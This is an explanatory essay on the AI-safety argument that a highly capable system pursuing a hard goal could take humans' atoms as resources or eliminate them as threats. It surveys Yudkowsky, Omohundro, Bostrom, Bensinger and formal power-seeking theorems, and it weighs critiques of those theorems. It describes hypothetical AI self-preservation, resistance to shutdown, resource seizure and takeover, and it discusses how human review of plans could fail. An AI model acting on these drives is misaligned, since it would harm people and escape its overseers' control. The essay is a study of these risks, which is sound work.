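# The "You Are Made of Atoms" Argument: Why a Plan for an Ambitious Goal Might Treat Humans as Resources or Threats

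## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

The "you are made of atoms" argument is a line of reasoning in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its conclusion is that an AI system far more capable than humans, working towards some very hard technological goal, could destroy humanity as a side effect. This could happen even if the system were merely indifferent to whether people live, rather than hostile to them. Human bodies and their surroundings contain matter and energy the system could use, and humans might also interfere with its work. In much the same way, a construction crew with nothing against ants destroys the nests in a field where it is building a house.

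The argument concerns goals far beyond present human engineering. The usual example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer, faster than the original. Harming people is not part of that goal, and a well-meaning medical project could even pursue it.

### The concepts behind it

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps with something else. If a woman buys a train ticket to see her sister in another city, seeing her sister is the final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. If her sister turns up at her door before she leaves, she no longer needs the ticket.

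According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, a few instrumental goals, such as getting resources, serve almost any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with cars on a page titled *Instrumental Convergence* in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Drivers are heading to different places, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel at some point, so a stranger can predict that stop without knowing where a car is going.

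The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. An accountant's skill, for example, doesn't determine whether they keep the books for a children's hospital or a smuggling ring. The thesis is a reply to the hope that enough intelligence would by itself make a machine kind, but it doesn't imply that intelligent machines are likely to be unkind.

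The argument needs both ideas. Orthogonality means a very capable system could have a goal that includes nothing about humans, and instrumental convergence gives that system a reason to take things humans need.

### From one sentence to a thesis

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. An AI, he wrote, "does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." The line comes from his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which Oxford University Press published in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2006) dated a draft of the chapter 31 August of that year, and an earlier draft was circulating by 6 June, when he answered a complaint about it on several mailing lists.

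People often get the wording slightly wrong, though the claim stays the same. Soares, MIRI's president, omits the "out" from "made out of atoms" in his essay *But why would the AI kill us*, and another common version begins "The AI neither hates you nor loves you". Even *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, puts love before hate and shortens the ending.

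A later rewording by Yudkowsky adds a reason why the AI might use your atoms, whereas the original sentence contains only the claim that it *can*. The rewording appears in a list of his statements that the economist and AI-risk sceptic Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted and answered. In it, Yudkowsky applied the line to a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He wrote that such a system doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. The system can't make paperclips from atoms that stay in your body.

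Much of the 2006 chapter is about a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence (an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work) could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so someone concludes that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This skips the question of whether the system would have any motive to bake them. Yudkowsky's first serious example of the fallacy is the inference that an AI able to wipe out humanity would decide to do so. Because he rejects that inference, he needs to give a motive, and the atoms sentence provides one that doesn't require malice.

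He also tries to describe powerful AI without borrowing from human psychology. He defines an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection is one example, and it affects everyone without hating anyone. Another is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns. Instrumental convergence reverses this, because the observer predicts a stop along the way but does not know the destination. The 2006 chapter has no general argument for this kind of prediction, and Yudkowsky cautions readers against sweeping statements about what all possible minds would do.

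The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made a statement that was nearly as sweeping. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, and it concerns sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". Omohundro identifies a number of "drives" in such systems, and he defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. His running example is a robot that plays chess, chosen because it sounds harmless. The drives are:

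- **Self-improvement.** A better algorithm pays off in every later game, so the robot has reason to study its own workings and upgrade them.
- **Rationality.** The robot has reason to make its goals explicit as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is) and to choose the actions with the highest expected score.
- **Protecting the utility function.** A future version of the robot with different goals would play less chess, which counts as a loss by the robot's present goals.
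- **Protecting the measure of success.** If the robot merely wants a high number in its internal register of wins, it can raise the number without playing. A robot that wants actual wins has reason to guard against this.
- **Self-protection.** A robot that someone has switched off wins no games.
- **Getting resources and using them efficiently.**

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a March 2008 talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) named the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Having more of them helps with almost any goal, and he adds that a system has no particular built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a milder version of the same drive, in which the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

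The whole list depends on the claim about rationality, which Omohundro supports with an argument from economics. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit inconsistencies like this, so a system that rewrites itself would have reason to remove them first. This part of the case is less secure than the rest because, as Bostrom (2012) observed in *The Superintelligent Will*, an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having incoherent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort.

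Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, formulated the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as people now usually discuss them. He dropped the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, though filing them serves many human goals. He defines an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of the agent's goal being achieved "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

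The argument starts with a claim that something would be useful to an agent and ends with a prediction about how the agent will behave. The prediction needs more support than the claim, because the agent must also notice that the thing is useful and have no stronger reason to hold back. Bostrom thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice.

Bostrom's own list has five entries:

| Convergent goal | Why it helps with most final goals |
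|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that is still around later can keep working on its goal |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its present final goals will go on acting for them |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions |
| Technological perfection | Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy can go into almost any project |

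He adds conditions that later retellings tend to leave out. An agent without an easy way to gather resources may find that getting more isn't worth the effort. The presence of other powerful agents also complicates matters in ways that he says nobody yet fully understands.

Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis just as cautiously. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a system could be extremely intelligent in this sense and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths, if there are any. The thesis also covers only what is possible, not how hard it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans. Bostrom does think that simple goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

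A footnote in the 2012 paper makes the same point as the atoms sentence, which is not in the main text: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The difference between "might" and "certainly" matters because the arguments about the two claims are very different. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to many more readers. It combined them with an account of how the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and gave examples such as a system that converts the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

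### From agents to plans

All of these versions are about agents with goals. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a restatement published in April 2023, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that the danger lies in plans. He considers it a common misconception that powerful AI would be dangerous because of self-awareness or something murky about "agents". A plan is a sequence of actions that, if carried out, pushes the world towards some state, and Bensinger counts thoughts and written outputs as actions too. He claims that even a plan drawn at random from all those that would achieve fast whole-brain emulation would very probably kill everyone if somebody executed it.

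Bensinger also explains both halves of Bostrom's footnote. The resources are human bodies and the food, water, air and sunlight that people live on. The threat is that humans could build a rival superintelligent AI that carries out a completely different plan. Bensinger grants that some successful plans would be harmless, but he thinks the vast majority would not be.

With this change, objecting that a computer program has no wants or survival instinct is not enough to answer the argument, because a written plan has none either. But a plan that is never produced or carried out hurts no one, so Bensinger also needs a claim about the systems that companies are actually building, which he makes separately.

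Yudkowsky and Soares returned to agents in 2025 in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mostly adding points about time. They argue that a superintelligence would prefer to have no rival superintelligences, since it might have to share the universe's resources with them or lose to them outright. Humans who have built one superintelligence can build another, on a schedule the first does not control, so the first has a deadline and a reason to act early, perhaps even before it is ready. Other things being equal, it would also favour fast plans over slow ones, because a plan that takes a week offers fewer chances for something to go wrong than one that takes a century. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about people, but they claim that if developers race to build systems that do not, the result is likely to be bad almost regardless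 of what those systems do want.

### The argument in six premises

Taken together, these versions rest on six premises:

1. Reaching a very hard technological goal takes great capability, enough to do a lot of other things as well, including dangerous ones.
2. More resources and fewer opponents make success likelier.
3. Humans, and the things they live on, are resources.
4. Humans are potential threats to the plan.
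5. Nothing in the goal weighs enough against harming humans.
6. Real AI systems will carry out plans of this kind.

Premises 1 to 4 give only a reason to harm people. Premise 5 adds that nothing in the goal cancels that reason, so a plan chosen only for how well it achieves the goal will tend to include the harm. These five premises are about plans, and premise 6 is needed to predict that the harm will actually happen.

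Premise 1 follows almost directly from the meaning of "very hard", and few people contest it. Premise 2 is also widely accepted as a rule of thumb, but people disagree about whether it applies to nearly all goals and whether having more always helps.

Premise 3 is beyond dispute as a matter of physics, but critics question whether human bodies and the human habitat are worth much to a system that could get matter and energy elsewhere. Whether premise 4 holds depends on how much stronger the AI system is than its operators. They plainly pose a threat to a system that is only slightly stronger, but may not to one that is vastly stronger. Even a system that needed to disarm people would not necessarily need to kill them.

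Premise 5 is disputed, and the orthogonality thesis does not settle it. The thesis establishes at most that a powerful system *could* be indifferent to humans. As MIRI noted in 2013, it equally allows for an AI that loves people and so would not want to take them apart for their atoms. Caplan, though sceptical, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but an AI could fail to be automatically nice without being completely indifferent, so this does not establish premise 5. Even a slight preference for keeping humans alive might be enough if doing so takes few resources. A system might also have little reason to seek more resources if it can fully meet its goal with limited ones.

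Premise 6 is the most contested. Someone can accept everything Bensinger writes about plans in the abstract and still doubt that training produces systems that would come up with the lethal ones. Bensinger thinks current methods are on track to produce something closer to a randomly drawn plan than to what a civilization of John von Neumanns (the famously brilliant mathematician) would devise. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation of a machine-learning system. His case therefore depends on the random plan being the closer approximation in the respects that matter for human survival.

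## Why would a plan for a hard goal include taking resources and removing threats?

In his post on MIRI's website, Bensinger supports his claim about plans with a thought experiment. Someone randomly draws a plan from all those that could be written in some formal language (one with exact rules, like a programming language), with each plan's chance of selection weighted by its length. The person knows only that carrying out the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation. They then press a button that executes it. Bensinger predicts that this would very probably kill all humans.

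One of his reasons is that the task is difficult. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. To make a copy that runs faster than the original, someone would need a way to record those neurons and their connections in detail, a working theory of what they do, and a lot of computing hardware. Anyone who could do all that could do many other things, some of them dangerous.

Bensinger also argues that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering and controlling as many resources as possible and eliminating potential threats. Spare scanners keep the work going when one breaks, and removing everyone who might cancel the project prevents its cancellation. These steps would help a plan for a moon base just as much. Humans are both resources and potential threats.

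He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself", since the list of plans didn't have to be written by a mind that hates humans. He thinks this seems odd to people because nearly every impressive plan they have seen came from other humans, who share most of their values and ways of thinking. A team of human engineers would, without even discussing it, leave out any steps that kill the neighbours, but a plan drawn at random could include them.

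Steps that greatly improve a plan's chances can be common among successful plans even if they are rare among all plans. This is why the odds of success matter when the person with the button already knows that the plan will work. A lottery works the same way. Suppose that for every 32 people who buy one ticket, one person buys 900. Heavy buyers are rare, but they hold 900 tickets for every 32 held by others, so the odds are about 28 to 1 that the winner is one of them.

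### A toy calculation

Bensinger gives no formula for weighting plans by length. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many possible plans, and they can't all be equally likely to be drawn. A standard choice is to halve a plan's weight for every extra bit (a 0 or 1) needed to write it down.

Counting gives some support for this rule. Suppose we draw a string of exactly 1,000 bits at random, with every string equally likely. A plan that needs 100 bits leaves 900 free for filler that has no effect, while a plan that needs 105 bits leaves 895, so the shorter plan appears in 32 times as many strings. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, an online discussion of a similar weighting for computer programs, covers the same point with code that never runs as the filler.

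The following toy calculation is the author's own and uses made-up numbers. It compares a plain plan with the same plan plus a step for taking resources. The extra step adds 5 bits, so the longer plan starts with 1/32 of the plain plan's weight.

On a hard task, suppose the plain plan succeeds 0.1% of the time and the grabbing plan 90% of the time, which is 900 times as often. Among plans that succeed, grabbing plans then lead by 900 to 32, or about 28 to 1. On an easy task, suppose the plain plan already succeeds 90% of the time and the extra step adds nothing. The plain plan then leads by 32 to 1. With *k* for the number of extra bits, the general rule is:

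odds in favour of grabbing = (grabbing plan's chance of success ÷ plain plan's chance of success) ÷ 2^*k*

The result for the hard task depends heavily on the 5 bits:

| Extra bits for the grabbing step | Its weight relative to the plain plan | Lead among successful plans on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | Grabbing, 900 to 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | Grabbing, 28 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/256 | Grabbing, 3.5 to 1 |
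| 10 | 1/1,024 | Plain, 1.1 to 1 |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | Plain, 36 to 1 |
| 20 | About one in a million | Plain, about 1,200 to 1 |

Here, the plan with the extra step comes out ahead only if the step takes less than about 10 bits to describe, and one typed character usually takes 8. Even a short instruction to take over the world's power stations would take far more than that. A plan with a 50-bit step comes out ahead only if the plain plan's chance of success is below about one in a quadrillion. The chance might really be that small for a goal far beyond human engineering, but that claim needs an argument.

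The table also leaves out harmless plans that become reliable in some other way. When such a plan is as reliable as the grabbing plan, the outcome depends on which takes fewer bits to write down. Suppose a careful plan seizes nothing, succeeds 90% of the time, and needs 12 extra bits. The grabbing plan is 7 bits shorter, so it beats the careful one by 128 to 1. If the careful plan needs only 3 extra bits, it beats the grabbing plan by 4 to 1.

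*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) paraphrases a conversation in which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Wentworth thinks most of the promising plans acquire resources, and do so in ways that are unfriendly to human values. Human values are complicated, so they take many more bits to specify than "choose whatever actions lead to this result."

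This is the kind of argument about length that the calculation needs, but it doesn't cover every plan. A bread recipe is harmless without describing human values, because following it affects little outside the kitchen. Wentworth's point applies only to plans that affect enough of the world that someone has to specify what they should leave alone.

How much power-seeking a plan is likely to involve depends partly on what the plan can consist of. In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tailcalled considered a plan that is a recipe for a mixture that a doctor injects into a cancer patient. The power-seeking solution would be something like a dose of nanobots that seize power and then do the research. That takes an enormous number of coordinated parts, so simpler mixtures far outweigh it. Most bad recipes would kill the patient along with the cancer.

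If a plan is a program that someone uploads to a server, it has to gain a lot of influence before it can help any patient, and seeking more power is then a much smaller step. Bensinger's thought experiment about a button doesn't specify what carries out the plan, so we can't tell which of these cases it resembles.

### Which tasks are hard enough?

Even if plans that grab resources dominate for some tasks, we still need to know which tasks those are. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on Raemon's post by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything. Ngo was willing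 to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer should be grouped with that task rather than with chess.

He also guessed that the argument would fail for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky had expressed a similar view in a September 2021 conversation with Ngo, which MIRI later published. Yudkowsky thought an AI might well prove theorems at a superhuman level without being much of an agent. He was more worried about science, where a system has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. Developing whole-brain emulation would require a lot of both.

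A reader of the MIRI post on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that even brain emulation is ambitious enough that a plan for it would include taking resources and removing threats. The reader argued that a hunter-gatherer, on hearing about airlines and microprocessor factories, might conclude that nobody could organise so much work without enslaving huge numbers of people and killing whoever got in the way.

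Bensinger answered that this analogy is entirely about humans, who bring human values to whatever they build. He thought people could develop whole-brain emulation themselves in many ways and easily get good outcomes. That is a large concession, because it means the same task, with the same opportunities to take resources, can be safe if the right planners take it on. The task creates a reason to take resources, but whether anything counts against taking them depends on how the planner chooses a plan.

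### What knowing that a plan works leaves open

Another reader of Bensinger's post disputed its central inference, arguing that knowing a plan would succeed is not enough to conclude that it is probably lethal. A fully worked-out plan to take over the world might be much longer than a modest plan that also works, and giving shorter plans more weight would then favour the modest one.

The reader also expected that defenders of the argument would probably reply that a plan with huge resources can survive many small changes to its details, so it has more successful variants than a fragile plan does. This favours lethal plans only if the extra variants outweigh the extra length.

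To support his claim that the "vast majority" of successful plans are dangerous, Bensinger would have to show that lethal plans are more numerous than harmless ones, or shorter, or so much more reliable that this outweighs their length. He argues that having resources and no opponents makes success more likely, but he doesn't estimate how much more likely, or compare the plans by length or number. His claim therefore goes beyond the reasons he gives for it. Wentworth's point about the complexity of human values provides some of the missing support, but without numbers.

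The size of the gain in reliability is also open to dispute. Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that an AI system would get its resources some other way if it doubted it could overpower humanity or thought the attempt was not worth it. If an attempt to seize resources in the toy calculation works 1% of the time and otherwise ends the project, the grabbing plan succeeds 0.9% of the time. That is still nine times as often as the plain plan, but the plain plan is favored by about 3.6 to 1 because it is shorter.

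The reader who raised the problem about length suspected that Bensinger was quietly assuming something else, that the AI will try to make success as probable as it can. Choosing plans this way can give a different answer. In the toy calculation, a system that always picks the plan with the best chance of success ignores length, so it will grab resources even on the easy task if doing so raises the chance from 90% to 90.1%. A system that considers plans from shortest to longest and stops at the first one with a better than even chance will choose the plain plan on the easy task. On the hard task it will reject the plain plan, and whether it then reaches a careful plan or a grabbing one depends on which is shorter.

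Bensinger stated this assumption openly in his exchange about the hunter-gatherer. He wrote that sufficiently powerful optimization behaves like maximizing for practical purposes, and that maximizing is dangerous when the objective leaves out what humans value. With that premise, the argument only needs the most reliable plan to be lethal, even if few successful plans are. But the premise is about how a system picks plans, and a claim about the space of plans can't establish it. Bensinger didn't argue for it in that exchange. Whether trained AI systems behave this way, or resemble a random draw at all, depends on their training.

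### Plans or agents?

Ngo objected to the whole framing. Replying to an earlier version that Bensinger had posted on Twitter, he wrote, "I'm worried about agents which try to achieve goals." He thought this was the core of the problem and that Bensinger was calling it a misconception. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a standard statement of the case for concern, is closer to Ngo's view. One of its premises is that people will be able to build AI systems with "agentic planning", meaning systems that make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives.

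Another reader defended Bensinger's emphasis, arguing that instrumental convergence is a property of the space of problems and isn't specific to agency. The reader thought an introduction should address this at the start because people get it wrong so often and so much depends on it.

The reader is right that the incentive comes from the situation and not from a particular goal, just as a thin wall around a bank's cash makes the job easier for any burglar, whatever the money is for. But Ngo is right that the incentive alone isn't enough for a catastrophe. Something also has to find the plan, and something has to carry it out. Most people who worry about AI expect a single system to do both.

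Yudkowsky has tried to show that finding such a plan, at least, doesn't require a mind. In the conversation with Ngo, he recalled asking people to picture a paperclip maximizer as a malfunctioning time machine. The machine has no thoughts and emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine's outputs will reflect that fact, even though nothing inside it wants anything.

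The idea came to him while he was writing a time-travel story that he never published. In the story, only self-consistent histories can happen, so events must lead to the traveller going back. The people who built the time machine would have prevented the trip if they had lived, and they end up dead even though no character plots against them.

So a plan can be dangerous without an agent behind it. Yudkowsky's time machine still emits only outputs that lead to more paperclips, regardless of their other effects, and this criterion plays the same role as an agent's final goal. The machine is also far more powerful than any real planner could be. Yudkowsky noted that it could in effect pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery, which a superintelligence couldn't do without rigging the draw.

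Ngo then asked about a system that only writes plans for humans to read and never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show them. For nanomachine designs, he saw no obvious difference in safety between a system that sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and one whose operators read the sequences and retype them into an email. Ngo himself added that a planner trained on human feedback about its plans may learn to write plans that get good feedback, which are not always good plans.

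He had more success with a narrower proposal, a planner that works only on descriptions of situations it isn't in. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but added that giving such a planner a description of the real world would make it the dangerous kind, without any change to its internal workings. Even so, Yudkowsky had accepted that the danger depends partly on the planner's goal, not only on the difficulty of the work.

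### Plans that people read first

Even if a plan does nothing until someone acts on it, Raemon sees two difficulties with having people read every plan and throw away the lethal ones. People may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and they may have to read a great many before they reach a good one. Wentworth thinks good plans are so rare that asking for 100 would not produce one, though he believes optimists imagine that perhaps half would be reasonable.

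Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in the comments how much the rarity of good plans matters. If people can recognise good plans, they can train a model to imitate their judgement and then search for plans the model rates highly. If only one plan in ten billion is good, rather than one in a hundred, the information needed to find it rises only from about 7 bits to about 33. He thought existing methods could supply that much, though he guessed the real requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits.

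Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, replied that if judging a plan properly takes ten hours, reading a hundred million plans to find one good one would take about 100,000 years. Steinhardt answered that people can also say which of two bad plans is closer to being good. Researchers had used such comparisons to teach an AI system to do a backflip, and the system could learn from them long before it managed a proper flip.

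Mistakes in checking are harder to overcome. A reader called JBlack supposed that people checking plans wrongly approve one in every million harmful ones. This error rate is excellent if there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, because the checkers then approve 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. But if there are 10^50 harmful plans for each good one, they approve 10^44 harmful plans for every good one.

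Steinhardt replied that people can double-check and combine several sources of information. Nine fully independent checks with that error rate would be enough to restore the ratio of 10,000 to 1. But as JBlack pointed out, the checks wouldn't be independent, because a plan with a flaw subtle enough to fool one expert has a good chance of fooling the next.

Soares doubted that people would get a complete plan to read. Nobody can write down in advance a list of moves that will beat a strong chess player, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies and the possibilities multiply too fast. A complete plan for a research project would likewise have to specify what to do after every possible experimental result, including results that would force the researchers to rethink the subject. A plan can be much shorter if it includes a reasoner, a system that looks at the results as they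 come in and decides what to do next.

A reader called Dweomite suggested that a hard problem might even be one where writing out the steps takes vastly more space than handing the job to such a system. Soares allowed that curing cancer might not be hard in this sense, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error could be enough. For tasks that are hard in this sense, the plan would amount to instructions to build a certain system and run it. The people reading the plan would then have to judge the goals of that system, which is the sort of agent Ngo was worried about.

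## Can it be proved that most goals favour seeking power?

Bensinger writes that the vast majority of successful plans are dangerous, but he doesn't count them. Other researchers have tried to prove something similar about goals. They describe a simplified world, define resources or power within it, and work out what an ideally rational agent would do there. Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how much we can learn from it about real AI systems.

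### A world divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) contains the result closest to the atoms sentence. The paper models a universe of separate regions, each in some state, and a single agent that acts in all of them step by step until it decides to halt. At each step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. A resource can be a technology as well as fuel or metal.

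The agent scores each region by its final state, adds up the scores, and picks the strategy that leads to the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region gets the same score whatever happens there. The atoms argument concerns the region where humans live.

Suppose the agent can do something in that region that eventually yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it takes to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". They first prove that if an indifferent agent can do this using resources that its best strategy leaves idle, then at least one of its best strategies includes taking something from the region. This is a weak result, since leaving the region alone might score just as well.

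Their second theorem rules out such a tie when the extra resources let the agent achieve more elsewhere. Every optimal strategy then takes something from the region. The third covers an agent that cares a little about the region. That agent still takes resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can permanently destroy a bit by burning it to get one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent cares about a region of three 0s and is indifferent to another region of three bits. Without touching the other region, it can only burn one 0 to flip another, leaving a single 1. If it burns all three bits in the other region, it ends up with three 1s. The two extra 1s are worth 2 points, so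 an agent that could lose at most 1 point by disturbing the other region would still take from it.

In this universe, the second region is little safer if the agent values 1s there. The agent flips some of the bits to 1 and burns the rest, because its goal always favours more 1s. The theorems also allow for an agent whose score drops sharply whenever it disturbs the region, and that agent would leave the region alone.

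In the model, an indifferent agent would leave a region alone only if taking resources from it used up more than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also apply this to the suggestion that a powerful AI would ignore humans because there is so much matter elsewhere. They reply that having other sources of a resource is no reason to pass up any one of them.

However, their model makes taking resources unusually easy. The agent acts in every region at once, so stripping one planet doesn't stop it from acting on another. Since only the final state counts, it also loses nothing by spending a long time gathering resources.

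Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge further limits. Their agent is more or less omniscient, and it stands outside the world it acts on, which makes its own survival awkward to model. The model can include other agents only if the main agent can predict how they will affect the results of its actions. The model also leaves open how many goals are indifferent enough for the theorems to apply.

### Counting reward functions

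In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what most goals would favour. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). In their models, the world has a finite number of states, each with a reward. At each step, the agent chooses an action that moves it to another state, and chance may affect which one.

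A reward function lists how much each state is worth, so it plays the role of a goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that lets an agent collect as much reward as possible. The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many reward functions:

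POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The definition subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left branch leads to an end state, A, where the agent stays forever. The right branch leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to B, C or D and stay there forever. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. At A, the agent gets 1/2 on average. At the junction, it can choose the best of three random numbers, which averages 3/4. The junction therefore has a power of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for A.

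Now suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and that A is worth 10, B is worth 3, C is worth 2 and D is worth 1. This agent should go left. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four end states. A gets the 10 in 6 of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18, so going right is best three times as often as going left. The same is true for any four different numbers.

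Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that if the long-run options down one branch include a relabelled copy of those down another, at least as many of these shuffled versions of a reward function favour the first branch as favour the second. This holds whichever reward function we start with.

If A stands for being switched off, most of the shuffled goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues give an example from Pac-Man in which moving left means immediate death, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions favour avoiding death, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

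This result isn't true by definition, because the option with more power isn't always the best one for most goals. In an environment from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the second. Power is an average over goals, so one state can have more power than another by being much better for a few goals, even if it is slightly worse for most.

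The theorem is about keeping options open, so it doesn't establish the atoms argument's claim about taking things from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower other agents. They also point out that weighting every shuffled goal equally is a choice. Designers try to specify good reward functions, so some goals are more likely than others in practice.

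Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It shows that it is enough for a decision-maker to be retargetable, a very broad condition which roughly means that someone could redirect it towards different options by changing its goal. At the fork, even an agent that sought the lowest reward would go right in 18 of the 24 cases, because three of the four end states are on that side. The tendency therefore doesn't require the agent to be good at getting what it wants.

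*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power-seeking as proved or measured wherever that is currently possible, but it lists only a few such settings: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and reinforcement learning in small grid-like worlds. It also notes that the theorems describe tendencies across many goals, so they don't establish what any particular agent will do.

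Alexander Turner has since become much more critical of his original paper. In July 2022, he wrote that he had failed to realise that a system trained with rewards may not be trying to get reward. During training, reward often controls how strongly each experience changes the system. A dog that gets biscuits for sitting may come to like sitting, or the person with the biscuits. Training could likewise leave an AI system with goals other than reward. If so, a theorem about policies that maximise reward might not apply even to a very capable trained system.

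Turner now thinks optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI alignment, and he says he misdirected thousands of hours of work on the theorems. He still finds the theorems informative about systems that base their decisions on something they care about, such as how many diamonds each decision would produce. He also thinks the 2022 paper, unlike the first, might apply to realistic agents.

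### Desires drawn at random

In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what follows if we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants. Gallow imagines a perfectly rational system called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. On average, Sia wants each possible world equally. Its desire for any given world is as likely to be above that average as below it, and we can't infer how much it wants one world from how much it wants another.

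Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would just delay the milk. A goal like this doesn't fit Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which has no penalty for delay.

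Gallow proves that in any one-off choice, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, because every set of desires that favours the first act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the second. When there are more than two acts, though, some are more likely than others to be the best. He finds that Sia will tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance. In many sequences of decisions, it will also tend to keep its present desires and to choose acts that give it more choices later.

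The last of these tendencies resembles the result at the fork. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days. Each day it can wait or take that day's prize, which ends the game. If Sia cares only about which prize it gets, it takes the first one only if it wants that prize more than the other nine, so it has a 9 in 10 chance of waiting.

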